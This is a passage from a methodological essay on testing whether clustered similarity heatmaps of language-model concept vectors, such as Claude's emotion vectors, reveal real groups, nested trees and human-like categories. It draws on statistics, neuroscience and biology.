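The test rarely mistakes a single cloud for several. Kimes and colleagues report no false alarms with 50 or 100 points in 1,000 dimensions, in 100 simulations of each setting they show, where about five would be expected. This is probably because the shape of a cloud is hard to estimate from so few points. The emotion vectors have the same problem, with 171 words in thousands of dimensions, so failing to reject the single cloud would be weak evidence that the emotions form one continuum.

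Rejecting a single Gaussian does not prove that there are separate groups either. Splitting a large sample from a one-dimensional Gaussian at the middle gives a cluster index of about 0.36. Splitting an evenly filled line the same way gives 0.25, which looks like stronger clustering even though the line has no gap. With enough points, the test can therefore reject a single Gaussian just because the data have a different shape. The test also doesn't account for how the items were chosen, so the nine hues picked from the colour wheel earlier would count as three groups under any reasonable test.

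A highly significant result does not make up for a weak null model. Li and colleagues compared their groups of jointly active directions with groups based on cosine similarity, and found agreement 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. But the groupings would also agree much better than shuffled ones if the directions formed a continuum and both methods cut it in similar places.

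### Why an ordinary test fails after clustering

Testing whether two clusters differ is circular if the same data produced the clusters, and the resulting error can be very large. If we split 100 numbers from a single bell curve at the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. An ordinary t-test then gives a value of about 13, where anything above 2 usually counts as significant. The test assumes the groups were chosen in advance, but here the split guaranteed a large difference. *Interpretable Clustering with the Distinguishability Criterion* (2024) describes the same failure for Ward clusters of 150 numbers from one bell curve.

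Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) show in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that splitting the data does not help. They clustered half of the points from a single cloud, assigned each remaining point to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, and tested only those new points. The p-values were still far too small. In the bell curve example, the first half of the data would set a cutoff near the middle, and each new number would go into the high or low group according to its own value, so the two groups would again be certain to differ.

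Their correction compares the observed difference only with data sets that would have produced the same two clusters. To find these, Gao and colleagues slide the two clusters together or apart along the line between their averages and leave everything else unchanged. In one of their examples, the averages were 4 units apart, and the algorithm still returned both clusters at any separation of 2.8 or more. The corrected p-value is

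p = P(separation ≥ 4) / P(separation ≥ 2.8)

with both probabilities calculated as if the true averages were equal. Suppose that, under this assumption, a separation of at least d has probability exp(−d²/2), as it could in two dimensions. The uncorrected p-value would be about 0.0003 and the corrected one about 0.017. If the clusters had survived only down to a separation of 3.5, the corrected value would be 0.15, since almost any data that produced those clusters would have shown a large difference.

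The method gives exact p-values if the items have independent Gaussian noise of known size. When researchers must estimate the noise, overestimating it still limits false positives in large samples but makes real differences harder to detect. *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance* (2023) addresses the case where the noise must be estimated, and *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the correction to k-means, the method that produced the ten emotion groups.

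Concept vectors allow a simpler safeguard. A researcher can form the groups from half of the stories and compare them using vectors computed from the other half. Each concept, such as "afraid", keeps its original group, so the researcher doesn't need to reassign it using the new data.

However, even a valid test of averages has limited bearing on claim 2, because two groups can have different averages without any gap between them. On the arousal line, the two branches average 0.5 and 3.33. If those positions are accurate, the difference is real and a good test should detect it, but the emotions still form a graded scale.

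### Allowing some items to belong nowhere

K-means puts every word in a group, and a dendrogram eventually joins every word to the rest, which may be why "infatuated" was grouped with "worthless". Density-based clustering identifies crowded regions and can leave the words between them ungrouped.

HDBSCAN, a widely used version, first computes each item's *core distance*, the distance to its kth nearest neighbour for a chosen k. It then replaces the distance between two items with the largest of their original distance and their two core distances, which pushes isolated items away from everything else. It applies single linkage to the new distances, drops branches below a minimum size, keeps those that persist over a wide range of densities, and labels the remaining items as noise. HDBSCAN is therefore less prone to chaining than ordinary single linkage.

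*HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* (Lim, Tantia and Sinem, 2024) applies this method to sparse-autoencoder directions from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, after reducing the number of dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring items together. UMAP can distort the empty space between neighbourhoods, so a gap in its output should be checked against the original vectors. The result also depends on k and the minimum group size. Still, a family of emotions that appears under several settings, while many words remain ungrouped, is better evidence for claim 2 than a family found by a method that has to put every word in a group.

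### Whether the same branches come back

The usual check on stability is the *bootstrap*. A researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original data, with replacement, so some items appear several times and about 37 per cent are left out. The researcher then rebuilds the tree and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times. The *bootstrap support* of a branch is the share of these trees that contain a branch with exactly the same members.

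Support of 95 per cent means that the branch rarely depends on which part of the data the researcher drew, not that it has a 95 per cent chance of being real. The conclusions a researcher can draw about the concepts from this support depend on what they resampled.

Kimes and colleagues describe pvclust, an R package by Suzuki and Shimodaira that adapts a method from the study of evolutionary trees. Pvclust keeps the items fixed and resamples the variables. For concept vectors, this means drawing 4,608 dimensions with replacement from the original 4,608. Suppose every dimension carries the five emotions' arousal scale with a different weight. Resampling then multiplies all the distances by the same factor, which leaves the tree unchanged, so the two false branches would have 100 per cent support.

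Leaving out concepts gives a very different answer. If one removes the five emotions in turn and repeats average linkage, the two main branches are:

| Emotion removed | Main branches |
|---|---|
| calm | {content, alert} and {excited, frantic} |
| content | {calm} and {alert, excited, frantic} |
| alert | {calm, content} and {excited, frantic} |
| excited | {calm, content, alert} and {frantic} |
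| frantic | {calm, content} and {alert, excited} |

"Alert" moves to the other main branch in two of the four trees that include it. The dimensions give consistent positions for the emotions, but the boundary between the branches depends on which other words are on the list. For the 171 emotions, a researcher could repeatedly drop a random fifth of the words, rebuild the tree, and count how often each remaining pair stays in the same main branch.

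Resampling texts tests whether there were enough of them. In the original recipe, the natural unit to resample is the topic, because each of the 100 topics supplies 12 stories for every emotion. Drawing the same topics for all 171 emotions keeps the topics balanced, and the researcher should repeat the centring and cleaning for each resample. With 1,200 stories per emotion, the main branches would probably have high support, but Claude wrote all the stories, and resampling them would not remove its influence.

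Researchers therefore need to vary the prompts and writers deliberately. They might ask for letters or dialogue instead of short stories, reword the request, or use another model as the writer. This will probably be the hardest test to pass. When Jeong changed the recipe, similarity tables from the same model were almost uncorrelated, and van der Ben and colleagues found that arousal depended heavily on who wrote the stories.

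A large branch can have low support even when most of its members stay together, because a branch of 40 words counts as missing if a single word moves elsewhere. Pvclust also calculates a corrected value from samples of several sizes, but neither this value nor ordinary support did well in simulations by Kimes and colleagues with three real groups in 1,000 dimensions. In the settings they show, the branches that were significant by ordinary support never gave the right number of groups, and those significant by the corrected value did so in at most 52 of 100 trials.

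### Whether the distances fit a tree

Stable groups may still have no nested arrangement. The usual measure of how well a dendrogram represents the original distances is the *cophenetic correlation*, which Robert Sokal and James Rohlf introduced in 1962. The *cophenetic distance* between two items is the height at which they first join, and the measure is the correlation between these heights and the original distances. For the five emotions under average linkage, the ten pairs are:

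| Pair | Distance, d | Cophenetic distance, c |
|---|---|---|
| calm, content | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| alert, excited | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| excited, frantic | 1.3 | 1.90 |
| alert, frantic | 2.5 | 1.90 |
| content, alert | 1.1 | 2.83 |
| calm, alert | 2.1 | 2.83 |
| content, excited | 2.3 | 2.83 |
| calm, excited | 3.3 | 2.83 |
| content, frantic | 3.6 | 2.83 |
| calm, frantic | 4.6 | 2.83 |

Both columns have an average of 2.3, so

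r = Σ(d − 2.3)(c − 2.3) / √[Σ(d − 2.3)² × Σ(c − 2.3)²] = 4.93 / √(13.40 × 4.93) ≈ 0.61

The cophenetic correlation of 0.61 means that the tree accounts for only 37 per cent of the variation in the distances (0.61² ≈ 0.37). A high correlation would be more encouraging but would not establish claim 3, because ten tight families, all equally far apart, would have a cophenetic correlation close to 1 and no larger branches.

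Two conditions test the distances themselves, without building a dendrogram first. One is the ultrametric condition described earlier, that the two largest of any three distances are equal. The other, the *four-point condition*, concerns any four items, which one can divide into two pairs in three ways. For each way, add the distances within the two pairs:

d(a, b) + d(c, e)
d(a, c) + d(b, e)
d(a, e) + d(b, c)

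The four-point condition holds if the two largest sums are equal. Distances that meet it fit an *additive tree*, in which the distance between two items is the length of the path between them along the branches. Unlike a dendrogram, an additive tree allows some items to sit at the end of longer branches than others. All ultrametric distances meet the four-point condition, but not all distances that meet it are ultrametric.

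The arousal line fails the ultrametric condition but passes the four-point condition, as any four points on a line do. For calm, content, alert and excited, the three sums are 2.2, 4.4 and 4.4, and the two largest are equal, as the condition requires. But the additive tree that fits these items is the line itself, which has no branches, so passing does not show that the items form nested groups.

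Four equally spaced points on a circle fail both conditions. If we measure distance along the circle and neighbours are 1 apart, opposite points are 2 apart. Any three of the points have distances of 1, 1 and 2, and the three ways of splitting the four points into pairs give total distances of 2, 2 and 4.

### When noise looks like a tree

Real distances are never exactly equal, so researchers have to decide how large a violation to tolerate. In many dimensions, small violations are weak evidence of a tree. Random vectors of 4,608 numbers are nearly perpendicular, so their dissimilarities are all close to 1. Among three such vectors, the two largest dissimilarities differ by about 0.012 on average. Random vectors therefore come within about 1 per cent of meeting the ultrametric condition, although they contain no tree. If all the distances were equal, every set of three items would meet the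 condition perfectly.

Concept vectors are less uniform than this. The first two components of Claude's emotion vectors account for about 41 per cent of their variation, so the distances between the vectors are not all alike. The remaining variation may be spread over many weaker directions, so some of the apparent fit to a tree could still come from the number of dimensions.

It helps to compare violations with the spread of the sums. For each set of four items, one can calculate

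(largest sum − middle sum) / (largest sum − smallest sum)

This score is 0 for a tree, 1 for the four points on the circle, and about 0.5 on average for random vectors in many dimensions. There are about 34 million sets of four among 171 words, so a random sample would be enough. However, tight groups also lower the score. If two words come from one compact family and two from another, the score is close to 0 whether or not the families belong to any larger branch.

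The comparison therefore needs the decoys described earlier for claim 3, whose groups are equally distant from one another and match the real groups in number, size and width. The real vectors support claim 3 only if they have a higher cophenetic correlation and a lower four-item score than these decoys.

The significance test for joins cannot replace this comparison. Kimes and colleagues simulated three groups in 1,000 dimensions, placed either in a row or at the corners of an equilateral triangle. When neighbouring centres were 12 units apart, their best version of the test found the top two joins significant, and so identified three groups, in all 100 simulations of each arrangement. But the dendrogram has to join two of the groups before adding the third, and in the triangle chance determines which two. The dendrogram therefore shows nesting that the groups don't have, even though both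 joins are significant.

### Trees, planes, rings and overlapping properties

A tree can also beat a null model and still fit the data less well than some other shape. In 1982, Sandra Pruzansky, Amos Tversky and J. Douglas Carroll compared additive trees with maps on a flat plane. The comparison is roughly fair because both use 2n − 3 parameters for n items, or 339 for 171 emotions. Trees tended to fit better for judgements about concepts, and planes for judgements about perceptual qualities such as colour. Either could fit emotion words better, because these words name concepts but also vary in degree of pleasantness and intensity.

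Pruzansky and colleagues also found that trees tend to produce many large distances and few small ones, and triangles with two long sides and one short one. Tight, well-separated groups produce the same patterns, so these signs, too, are more useful for choosing between a tree and a plane than for proving that groups nest.

In 2008, Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum widened the search with a program that compared eight forms, including separate groups, a chain, a ring, a tree and a grid. It scored each form by how well it explained the data, with a penalty for complexity. The program chose a tree for animals, a ring for colours, and a chain for US Supreme Court judges, whom it arranged roughly from liberal to conservative. This is closer to the test needed for a concept heatmap because it compares a tree with alternatives, although it can only identify the best of the eight forms.

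For emotions, the ring is a serious rival. Psychologists often place emotions around a circle, with valence on one axis and arousal on the other. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* looks for the same arrangement in three models. The study asked each model to rate 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, then found the combinations of principal components that best matched those ratings. When it placed the emotion vectors on the two resulting axes, they formed a rough circle. It measured roundness by dividing the average distance from the circle's centre by the standard deviation of those distances:

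| Model | Circularity |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.76 |

A perfect ring would have an infinite score, while points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.83. The result for Qwen3 14B is therefore no more ring-like than a filled disc, and the evidence for an empty centre is much stronger in Llama.

The study's method of fitting the axes also favours a circle. In Llama, positions on the axes correlated with the model's own ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, so if the ratings form a circle, the positions are likely to form one too. The study acknowledges that its method aligns the axes with the ratings, but points out that a circle was not guaranteed, because the vectors come from texts and the ratings from single words. In a more independent check on 44,728 words with human ratings, the best correlations were 0.71 for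 valence and 0.23 for arousal, which supports the valence axis much more strongly than a full circle.

The two axes also omit most of the dimensions that a heatmap includes. The emotions could form a rough ring in one plane and tighter families in other directions. To choose between a ring and a tree, a researcher would have to fit both to the same similarities and see which better predicts the similarity of pairs left out of the fitting.

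Concepts may also share several properties that group them in different ways. Suppose that content and excited are pleasant, gloomy and furious are unpleasant, content and gloomy are calm, and excited and furious are intense. Content then shares one property with excited, one with gloomy and none with furious. If distance is the number of properties that differ, the four emotions have the same distances as the four points on the circle. A dendrogram could group the emotions by pleasantness or by intensity, but either grouping would hide the other.

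Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, recover such overlapping properties from a similarity matrix S. They look for a table W, with one row per item and one column per property, such that

S ≈ W Wᵀ

No entry in W can be negative, so properties can add to a similarity but never cancel one another. An item can have a high value for several properties at once, as "excited" does for both "pleasant" and "intense". To choose the number of properties, the method hides some of the similarities and finds which number best predicts them. Mahner and colleagues applied it to human judgements, brain recordings and an image model, among other data. The number of properties ranged from 2 to 268, and in the datasets with few missing similarities the method typically accounted for 88 per cent of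 the variation.

The method requires similarities that are zero or higher, so the researcher has to rescale a centred heatmap before using it. W can also represent nested categories, with one column for animals and another for birds, so a good fit would not rule out a tree. To check for a tree, the researcher can compare the columns. If the members of one property nearly always fall inside or outside another, the concepts nest. If the properties cross, as valence and arousal do in the example, a dendrogram will misrepresent some of the similarities whichever linkage the researcher uses.

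If the emotion vectors passed all these tests and a tree still predicted their similarities best, that would be good evidence for claims 2 and 3 about this set of words, texts and layers, but it would leave claim 4 open.

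## Measuring agreement with human categories

The tests for groups and nesting don't use human labels, so a set of vectors could pass all of them and still form a tree that no person would draw. Measuring how closely a model's tree resembles a human one requires a reference tree of human categories, a rule for comparing the two trees, and an estimate of how well they would match by chance. Reading the words on each branch is a poor substitute, because people can think of a name for almost any branch that contains a few related words.

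### Scoring a match

A reference tree for eight concepts might pair robin with sparrow, salmon with trout, hammer with saw, and car with bus, all at height 1. The birds and fish join at height 2 as living things, the tools and vehicles join at height 2 as non-living things, and the two groups join at height 4. A model's dendrogram could have the same heights and the same living and non-living groups, but pair robin with salmon, sparrow with trout, hammer with car, and saw with bus.

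One common score, r, is calculated like the cophenetic correlation, but it correlates the height at which each pair of concepts joins in the model's dendrogram with the pair's distance in the reference tree. Here, r = 0.90 across the 28 pairs of eight concepts. Using the original distances between the vectors instead of the dendrogram heights avoids the distortions of linkage, but then a high correlation does not show that the model's own distances form a tree.

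An ordinary significance test would exaggerate the evidence, because the 28 distances come from only eight concepts, and moving one concept changes seven of them. The *Mantel test* allows for this. It shuffles the concepts among the places in the reference tree, recalculates r, and repeats this thousands of times:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with r at least as high as the real r) / (1 + number of shuffles)

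The *adjusted Rand index* compares two flat groupings, so the researcher first has to cut both trees into groups. It is

ARI = (m − e) / (½(a + b) − e), where e = ab / N

Of the *N* pairs of concepts, *a* pairs share a group in the model, *b* pairs share one in the reference, and *m* pairs share one in both. The value of *m* expected by chance is *e*. The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random groupings of the same sizes.

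Other measures compare the trees directly. The *Robinson–Foulds distance* counts the branches that appear in only one of the two trees. A triplet score takes every set of three concepts and checks whether both trees join the same two first. For the eight concepts, the scores are:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all 28 pairs | 0.90 |
| Correlation within living things | −0.50 |
| Correlation within non-living things | −0.50 |
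| Adjusted Rand index, two groups | 1 |
| Adjusted Rand index, four groups | −0.17 |
| Reference branches found in the model's tree | 2 of 6 |
| Triplets on which the trees agree | 48 of 56 |

The same two trees can therefore appear to match perfectly or worse than chance, depending on the measure. The correlation doesn't reflect the overall scale of the distances, and a rank-based version doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between them either. The adjusted Rand index leaves out heights and nesting, and it depends entirely on the cut, so reporting only the best cut would inflate the match. A count of shared branches also leaves out heights and, like bootstrap support, counts a nearly right branch as a miss. The triplet score is high here mainly because the trees agree on all 48 triplets that include concepts from both halves.

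Human taxonomies also complicate branch counts, because they often divide a category into several equal parts, while most clustering programs join two groups at a time. Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* that about 64 per cent of the branch points in a large taxonomy of organisms have three or more children. Any way of splitting these into twos is arbitrary. A dendrogram will therefore contain branches that the reference lacks, and a fair score should not count them as errors.

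### Chance matches and the broadest split

Eight concepts can form two groups of four in 8! / (4! × 4! × 2) = 35 ways. If a model's tree splits them into two fours at random, it has a 1 in 35 chance, or 2.9 per cent, of separating living from non-living things perfectly. A researcher who tried five layers with four linkages each would have 20 trees. If these were independent, the chance of at least one perfect match would be 44 per cent. Trees from neighbouring layers are usually related, so the actual probability would be lower, but it could still be far above 2.9 per cent. A longer list makes a perfect match by chance much less likely, since sixteen concepts can form two groups of eight in 6,435 ways.

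The Mantel test does not fix this problem. In the example, a shuffle can reach r = 0.90 only if it restores the two halves, so p is about 1/35. A researcher could report a correlation of 0.90 and a significant p-value for two trees that give every concept a different closest relative. The broadest split dominates the score because 16 of the 28 pairs cross it, and those pairs have the largest distances.

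Scores calculated within each branch show the disagreement, but the branches must be reasonably large. Four concepts can form two pairs in only three ways. One gives a correlation of 1 and the other two give −0.50, so −0.50 is the most likely result of random pairing, and even a perfect score would arise by chance a third of the time. With larger branches, a researcher can shuffle labels within each branch but not between branches. Every shuffle then keeps the broad split, so the split alone cannot produce a significant result. For the emotion vectors, this would test whether the match holds among the unpleasant words alone.

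### Choosing the reference tree

People categorize the same things in different ways. WordNet groups things by kind, so a dog belongs with wolves, while a thematic grouping might put it with leashes and kennels. For emotions, *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Okawa and colleagues, 2025) uses an "emotion wheel" from psychology that sorts 135 words into love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear. The valence and arousal scales have no branches. The same result can therefore match one reference and not another. Claude's k-means groups put "amazed" with "afraid", which is an error if surprise and fear are separate branches, but reasonable if the reference is arousal.

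*Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) uses its own lists of categories instead of WordNet, because WordNet's hierarchy is often unintuitive. Hand-picked lists avoid that problem but tend to leave out borderline cases.

Any of these references might be a sensible choice before the analysis, but choosing one after seeing the dendrogram inflates the match. If three unrelated references each have a 1 in 35 chance of matching perfectly, the chance that at least one does is about 8 per cent. A researcher can correct for this by scoring every candidate reference in each shuffle, keeping the best score, and comparing the best score from the real data with those. The same correction works for a choice of layer, linkage or cut, but it cannot work for a reference that someone made up to fit the clusters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named its ten emotion groups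 after k-means had formed them, so the fit between names and members is weak evidence of agreement with human categories.

The reference with the highest score is not always the right one. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated responses that depended on a known set of 20 features, then made a rival set by replacing some of the features. They tested how often several methods, including correlations between tables of distances, preferred the true set. The success rate depended on the distance measure, the type of correlation and the preprocessing. In simulated brain scans, reweighting the features to fit the data improved the match for both sets but did not consistently make them easier to tell apart. Adjusting the branch lengths of a human tree to fit a heatmap could have the same effect.

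### Controls with shuffled and rival trees

Yamada and colleagues used shuffled trees to study the errors of an image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, which belong to 20 broader groups. For each test picture, they split the classifier's error into a part between the broad groups and a part within them. They summarised the split by its entropy, which is lower when the error is concentrated at one level.

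The real tree had an entropy of 0.576, compared with an average of 0.632 for 1,000 trees with randomly reassigned classes (p < 0.001). These values correspond to about 74 and 67 per cent of the error falling within the broad groups. An even spread over the tree's 19 broad and 80 fine distinctions would also give about 67 per cent. In an untrained network, the real tree did no better than the shuffled ones (p = 0.73), so the result came from training, not the network's design. This is good evidence that the classifier tends to confuse related classes. But it concerns output errors, and a two-level tree cannot be used to test whether groups nest in larger groups.

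Fedzechkina and colleagues used a stricter control in Pythia 12B, an open language model. They called a neuron an "expert" on a concept if its activity helped distinguish sentences containing that concept from other sentences. For each of ten categories, they found the neurons that were experts on all four of its members, and calculated what share were also experts on the category word. For "animal", whose members were cat, dog, cheetah and horse, the share was 42 per cent.

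One baseline paired "animal" with random concepts such as jacket, liver, doctor and red, which gave 0.6 per cent. The other paired it with the members of a randomly chosen category, such as sock, shirt, jeans and jacket, which gave 8 per cent. The second baseline is more demanding because the four members are related to each other and only the category word is wrong. Across the ten categories, the figures for correct pairings ranged from 32 to 76 per cent, and neither baseline exceeded 15 per cent. Sentences about dogs may also mention animals, so the test sentences could account for part of the overlap. None of the ten categories contained another, so the baselines cover only one step of a hierarchy.

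The same study shows how much a match can depend on what the researcher extracts from a model. Human similarity ratings for 1,000 word pairs correlated at 0.79 with the overlap between expert neurons in Pythia 12B. Their correlation with the cosines between final-layer word vectors was at most 0.25 across the three Pythia models tested. A poor match in a heatmap may therefore result from the choice of vectors rather than a lack of human-like structure in the model.

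Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, shuffled emotion labels. They asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to name the emotion in online comments and kept the activations only when the models answered correctly, which happened for fewer than a fifth of the comments. For each pair of emotions, they trained a simple classifier to tell the activations apart and used its accuracy as a distance. They used these distances to place the emotions on a flat map, then rotated and scaled the map to fit human ratings of valence and arousal.

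Rotation and scaling would improve the fit of even a meaningless map, so Choi and Weber shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times and repeated the fitting each time. The real map fitted significantly better than the shuffled versions in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. At the usual 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce about two such layers in each model.

The human ratings form a continuous plane, so the result supports agreement on valence and arousal but is not evidence for or against a tree structure. The agreement may also cover only a small part of the geometry. In Gemma, the distances among 20 emotions were spread over about 17 effective dimensions, out of a maximum of 19 for 20 points. Most of the structure a heatmap of these emotions would show could therefore lie outside the plane that matched the human ratings.

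### The dispute over trees in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have argued over a very similar figure. In monkeys, the inferotemporal cortex is the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects by sight. *Object Category Structure in Response Patterns of Neuronal Population in Monkey Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Kiani, Esteky and colleagues, 2007) reports how 674 of its cells responded to 1,084 pictures. The team recorded from one or two cells at a time, over several months, in two monkeys, as co-author Tanaka explains in *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex* (2017). Pictures from the same category tended to produce similar response patterns across the cells. Clustering the pictures by these patterns gave a tree that separated animate from inanimate objects, with finer branches for faces, body parts and several kinds of animal.

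*Matching categorical object representations in inferior temporal cortex of man and monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) compared monkeys' and people's responses to the same 92 pictures, using cell recordings for the monkeys and brain scans for the people. The clustering trees for both species divided animate from inanimate objects, with smaller clusters for faces and bodies among the animate ones. Similarities between individual pictures within each category also matched across the species, so the agreement extended beyond the broadest split.

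*Object representations match closely between man and monkey*, from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes a score for single items. Each picture's score is the correlation between its distances to the 91 other pictures in the monkey data and the same distances in the human data. The same score, applied to emotion words, would identify those whose neighbours differ between a model and people. The paper also reports that neither early visual cortex nor simple image models produced the category clusters, which seemed to rule out basic visual features as the explanation.

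Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013) reached a different conclusion in *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure of Visual*. They recorded 94 cells in two monkeys that viewed 213 greyscale pictures, and made a clustered similarity heatmap of the responses. The clustering tree partly sorted the objects by area, but did not separate animate from inanimate ones. Objects with above-median area made up more than 60 per cent of one main branch and about 20 per cent of the other, while about 40 per cent of the objects in each branch were animate.

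Baldassi and colleagues compared clusters of responses with three sets of categories, one based on meaning, one on shape as measured by an object-recognition model, and one on basic properties such as brightness. Faces formed a cluster, but it also contained other round things, including a cup, a ball and a sea urchin. Fish were mixed with other long, horizontal objects. Four-limbed animals were the clearest category that visual similarity did not explain.

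The choice of shuffle had a large effect. The collection contained at least two very similar pictures of most objects, such as two hats or two horses, and these tended to produce similar responses. Shuffling single pictures separates such "twins", which makes the real categories look unusually coherent. When Baldassi and colleagues moved twins together, far fewer categories overlapped significantly with the clusters, after correction for the number of tests:

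| Basis of the categories | Categories tested | Significant when shuffling pictures | Significant when shuffling sets of twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Shape | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| Basic visual properties | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Lists of emotion words also contain near-synonyms, such as "afraid", "scared" and "frightened". If a Mantel test shuffles all 171 words separately, each near-synonym counts as further evidence for the human tree. Shuffling whole sets of synonyms would test the larger branches more fairly.

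Baldassi and colleagues offered several reasons why their results disagreed with those of earlier studies. Those studies used colour pictures, and the pink and brown of skin and fur could have made the animate objects cluster together. Their shape model also had 24,451 output units, compared with 674 in an earlier version, so it may have captured similarities that the earlier one missed. However, they had far fewer cells and pictures than Kiani and colleagues and sampled a smaller area of cortex. They argued that a larger sample would probably not change the overall result, but they could not confirm this with their data.

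Their results also partly support the other view. After they removed visually similar members from each category, a linear classifier could still separate animate from inanimate objects better than chance, so the information was present even though the main branches did not show it.

Later work has not settled whether visual features or category membership better explains the groupings in inferotemporal cortex. *Intrinsic Structure of Visual Exemplar and Category Representations in Macaque Brain* used brain scans of monkeys and again found the animate–inanimate division there, with a cluster of faces inside the animate branch. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2016), in *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, note that earlier studies had found contributions from both visual features and category membership. Toosi, Karami and colleagues (2025), in *The spatial frequency representation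 predicts category coding in the inferior temporal cortex*, link category coding to spatial frequency, which measures how fine or coarse an image's detail is.

The same category tree can appear across species and measurement methods while its cause remains in dispute. Members of a category usually look alike, so a match with the category tree is partly a match with visual similarity. For language models, word statistics are a similar alternative explanation.

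### Trees built from behaviour

Researchers can also build a tree from a model's answers and check whether it agrees with trees from other tasks. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, did this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. Their three human data sets were lists of features from Dutch speakers in Belgium, Americans' choices about which of two words was closer to a third, and Americans' similarity ratings on a seven-point scale. They turned each data set into a three-dimensional map, aligned the maps, and scored how well each pair matched, with 1 being a perfect match. The scores were 0.96 for feature lists and choices, 0.84 for feature lists and ratings, and 0.72 for choices and ratings.

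They then gave the same tasks to GPT-3, a model from 2020. Its maps matched the human ones to very different degrees:

| GPT-3's task | Human feature lists | Human choices | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Choices | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

GPT-3's maps also agreed less with one another than the human maps did. The map based on its ratings accounted for less than half the variation in either of the other two. Suresh and colleagues suggested that people rely on a common core of concepts across tasks, while the model's structure depends on the prompt.

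Much of the 0.96 could come from the broad split between tools and reptiles, because the human trees separated the two groups sharply and, except in the feature lists, showed little structure inside them. The problem is clearer in GPT-3's choices, which scored 0.80 against human choices even though Suresh and colleagues observed that the arrangement within each group looked very different from the human one. Separate scores for each group would show whether people really are more consistent at the finer levels.

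GPT-3 is much less capable than current models, and its poor similarity ratings may reflect its trouble with a numerical scale more than its concepts. Some models came closer to the human structure when prompted to reason step by step, but none became as consistent across tasks as people are.

More recent work still finds weak agreement at the lowest level of human taxonomies. For *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers and eight models to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as kinds of dog or pasta. Overall alignment was low and varied by domain. A kind counted as real if the phrase appeared in a large collection of Italian text. Llama 3.1 70B did best on this test, with 82 per cent, but it also invented some kinds by extending familiar patterns, such as a "red California fir". Across the models, 85 per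 cent of the kinds of food they listed passed, but only 52 per cent of the kinds of plant. People also gave the largest number of common answers for foods and the smallest for plants. A model could therefore match the upper levels of a human taxonomy but be unreliable at the lowest.

Zhao and colleagues built emotion trees from the probabilities that models give to words. They used 5,000 short descriptions of situations, each followed by "The emotion in this sentence is", and recorded the probability of each of the 135 emotion words as the next word. If Y is the table of probabilities, with one row per situation, then

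C = YᵀY

gives a high value to two emotions that tend to be likely in the same situations. Emotion a becomes a child of emotion b if

C(a, b) / total(a) > t, and C(a, b) / total(b) < C(a, b) / total(a)

where total(a) is the sum of a's row in C and t is a chosen threshold. Suppose C(optimism, joy) is 4, the total for optimism is 10 and the total for joy is 40. The two ratios are 0.4 and 0.1, so with a threshold of 0.3, optimism becomes a child of joy.

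GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree. In Llama 3.1, the trees grew larger and deeper as model size increased from 8 billion to 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Words from the same part of the emotion wheel tended to share a parent, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a qualitative alignment with the human hierarchy. However, the growth in depth alone does not show that the trees matched that hierarchy more closely.

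The direction of the links may simply reflect word frequency. The second condition holds whenever total(b) is larger than total(a), so the parent is always the word with the larger total. Joy could rank above optimism just because "joy" is a more common way to finish the sentence, whether or not the model treats optimism as a kind of joy. Word frequency does not explain why particular words are linked, but its effect on direction makes the tree weaker evidence of a hierarchy. Building trees from shuffled probabilities, while keeping each word's overall frequency the same, would show how much of the depth comes from frequency.

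In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 405B had to identify the emotion in stories written to suggest one of the 135 words. It chose the exact word 15.2 per cent of the time and a word from the correct group, out of six main groups, 87.1 per cent of the time. Always answering with a sadness word would get the group right only about 27 per cent of the time, so the broad agreement is real. The low score for exact words is harder to interpret, because many of the words are near-synonyms and a wrong answer may mean almost the same as the correct one.

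## What biology learned from classifying by overall similarity

Biologists spent decades arguing over what a tree of similarities can show. In the late 1950s, a few proposed classifying organisms from long lists of traits, without any assumptions about evolution. Critics objected that the resulting trees depended on hidden choices and could group the wrong organisms together. Most of these objections also apply to concept heatmaps. But biologists could check their trees against organisms' history of descent. It is unclear whether a network has anything comparable.

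### Classifying without a theory of descent

In the 1950s, experts classified organisms using skills they found hard to write down. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson later listed eight steps, from choosing specimens to naming groups. But as Sterner (2014) recounts in *Well-Structured Biology*, Simpson expected a good deal of "overlapping, jumping, and backtracking". Two experts on the same insects could follow different procedures, and no rule settled which was better.

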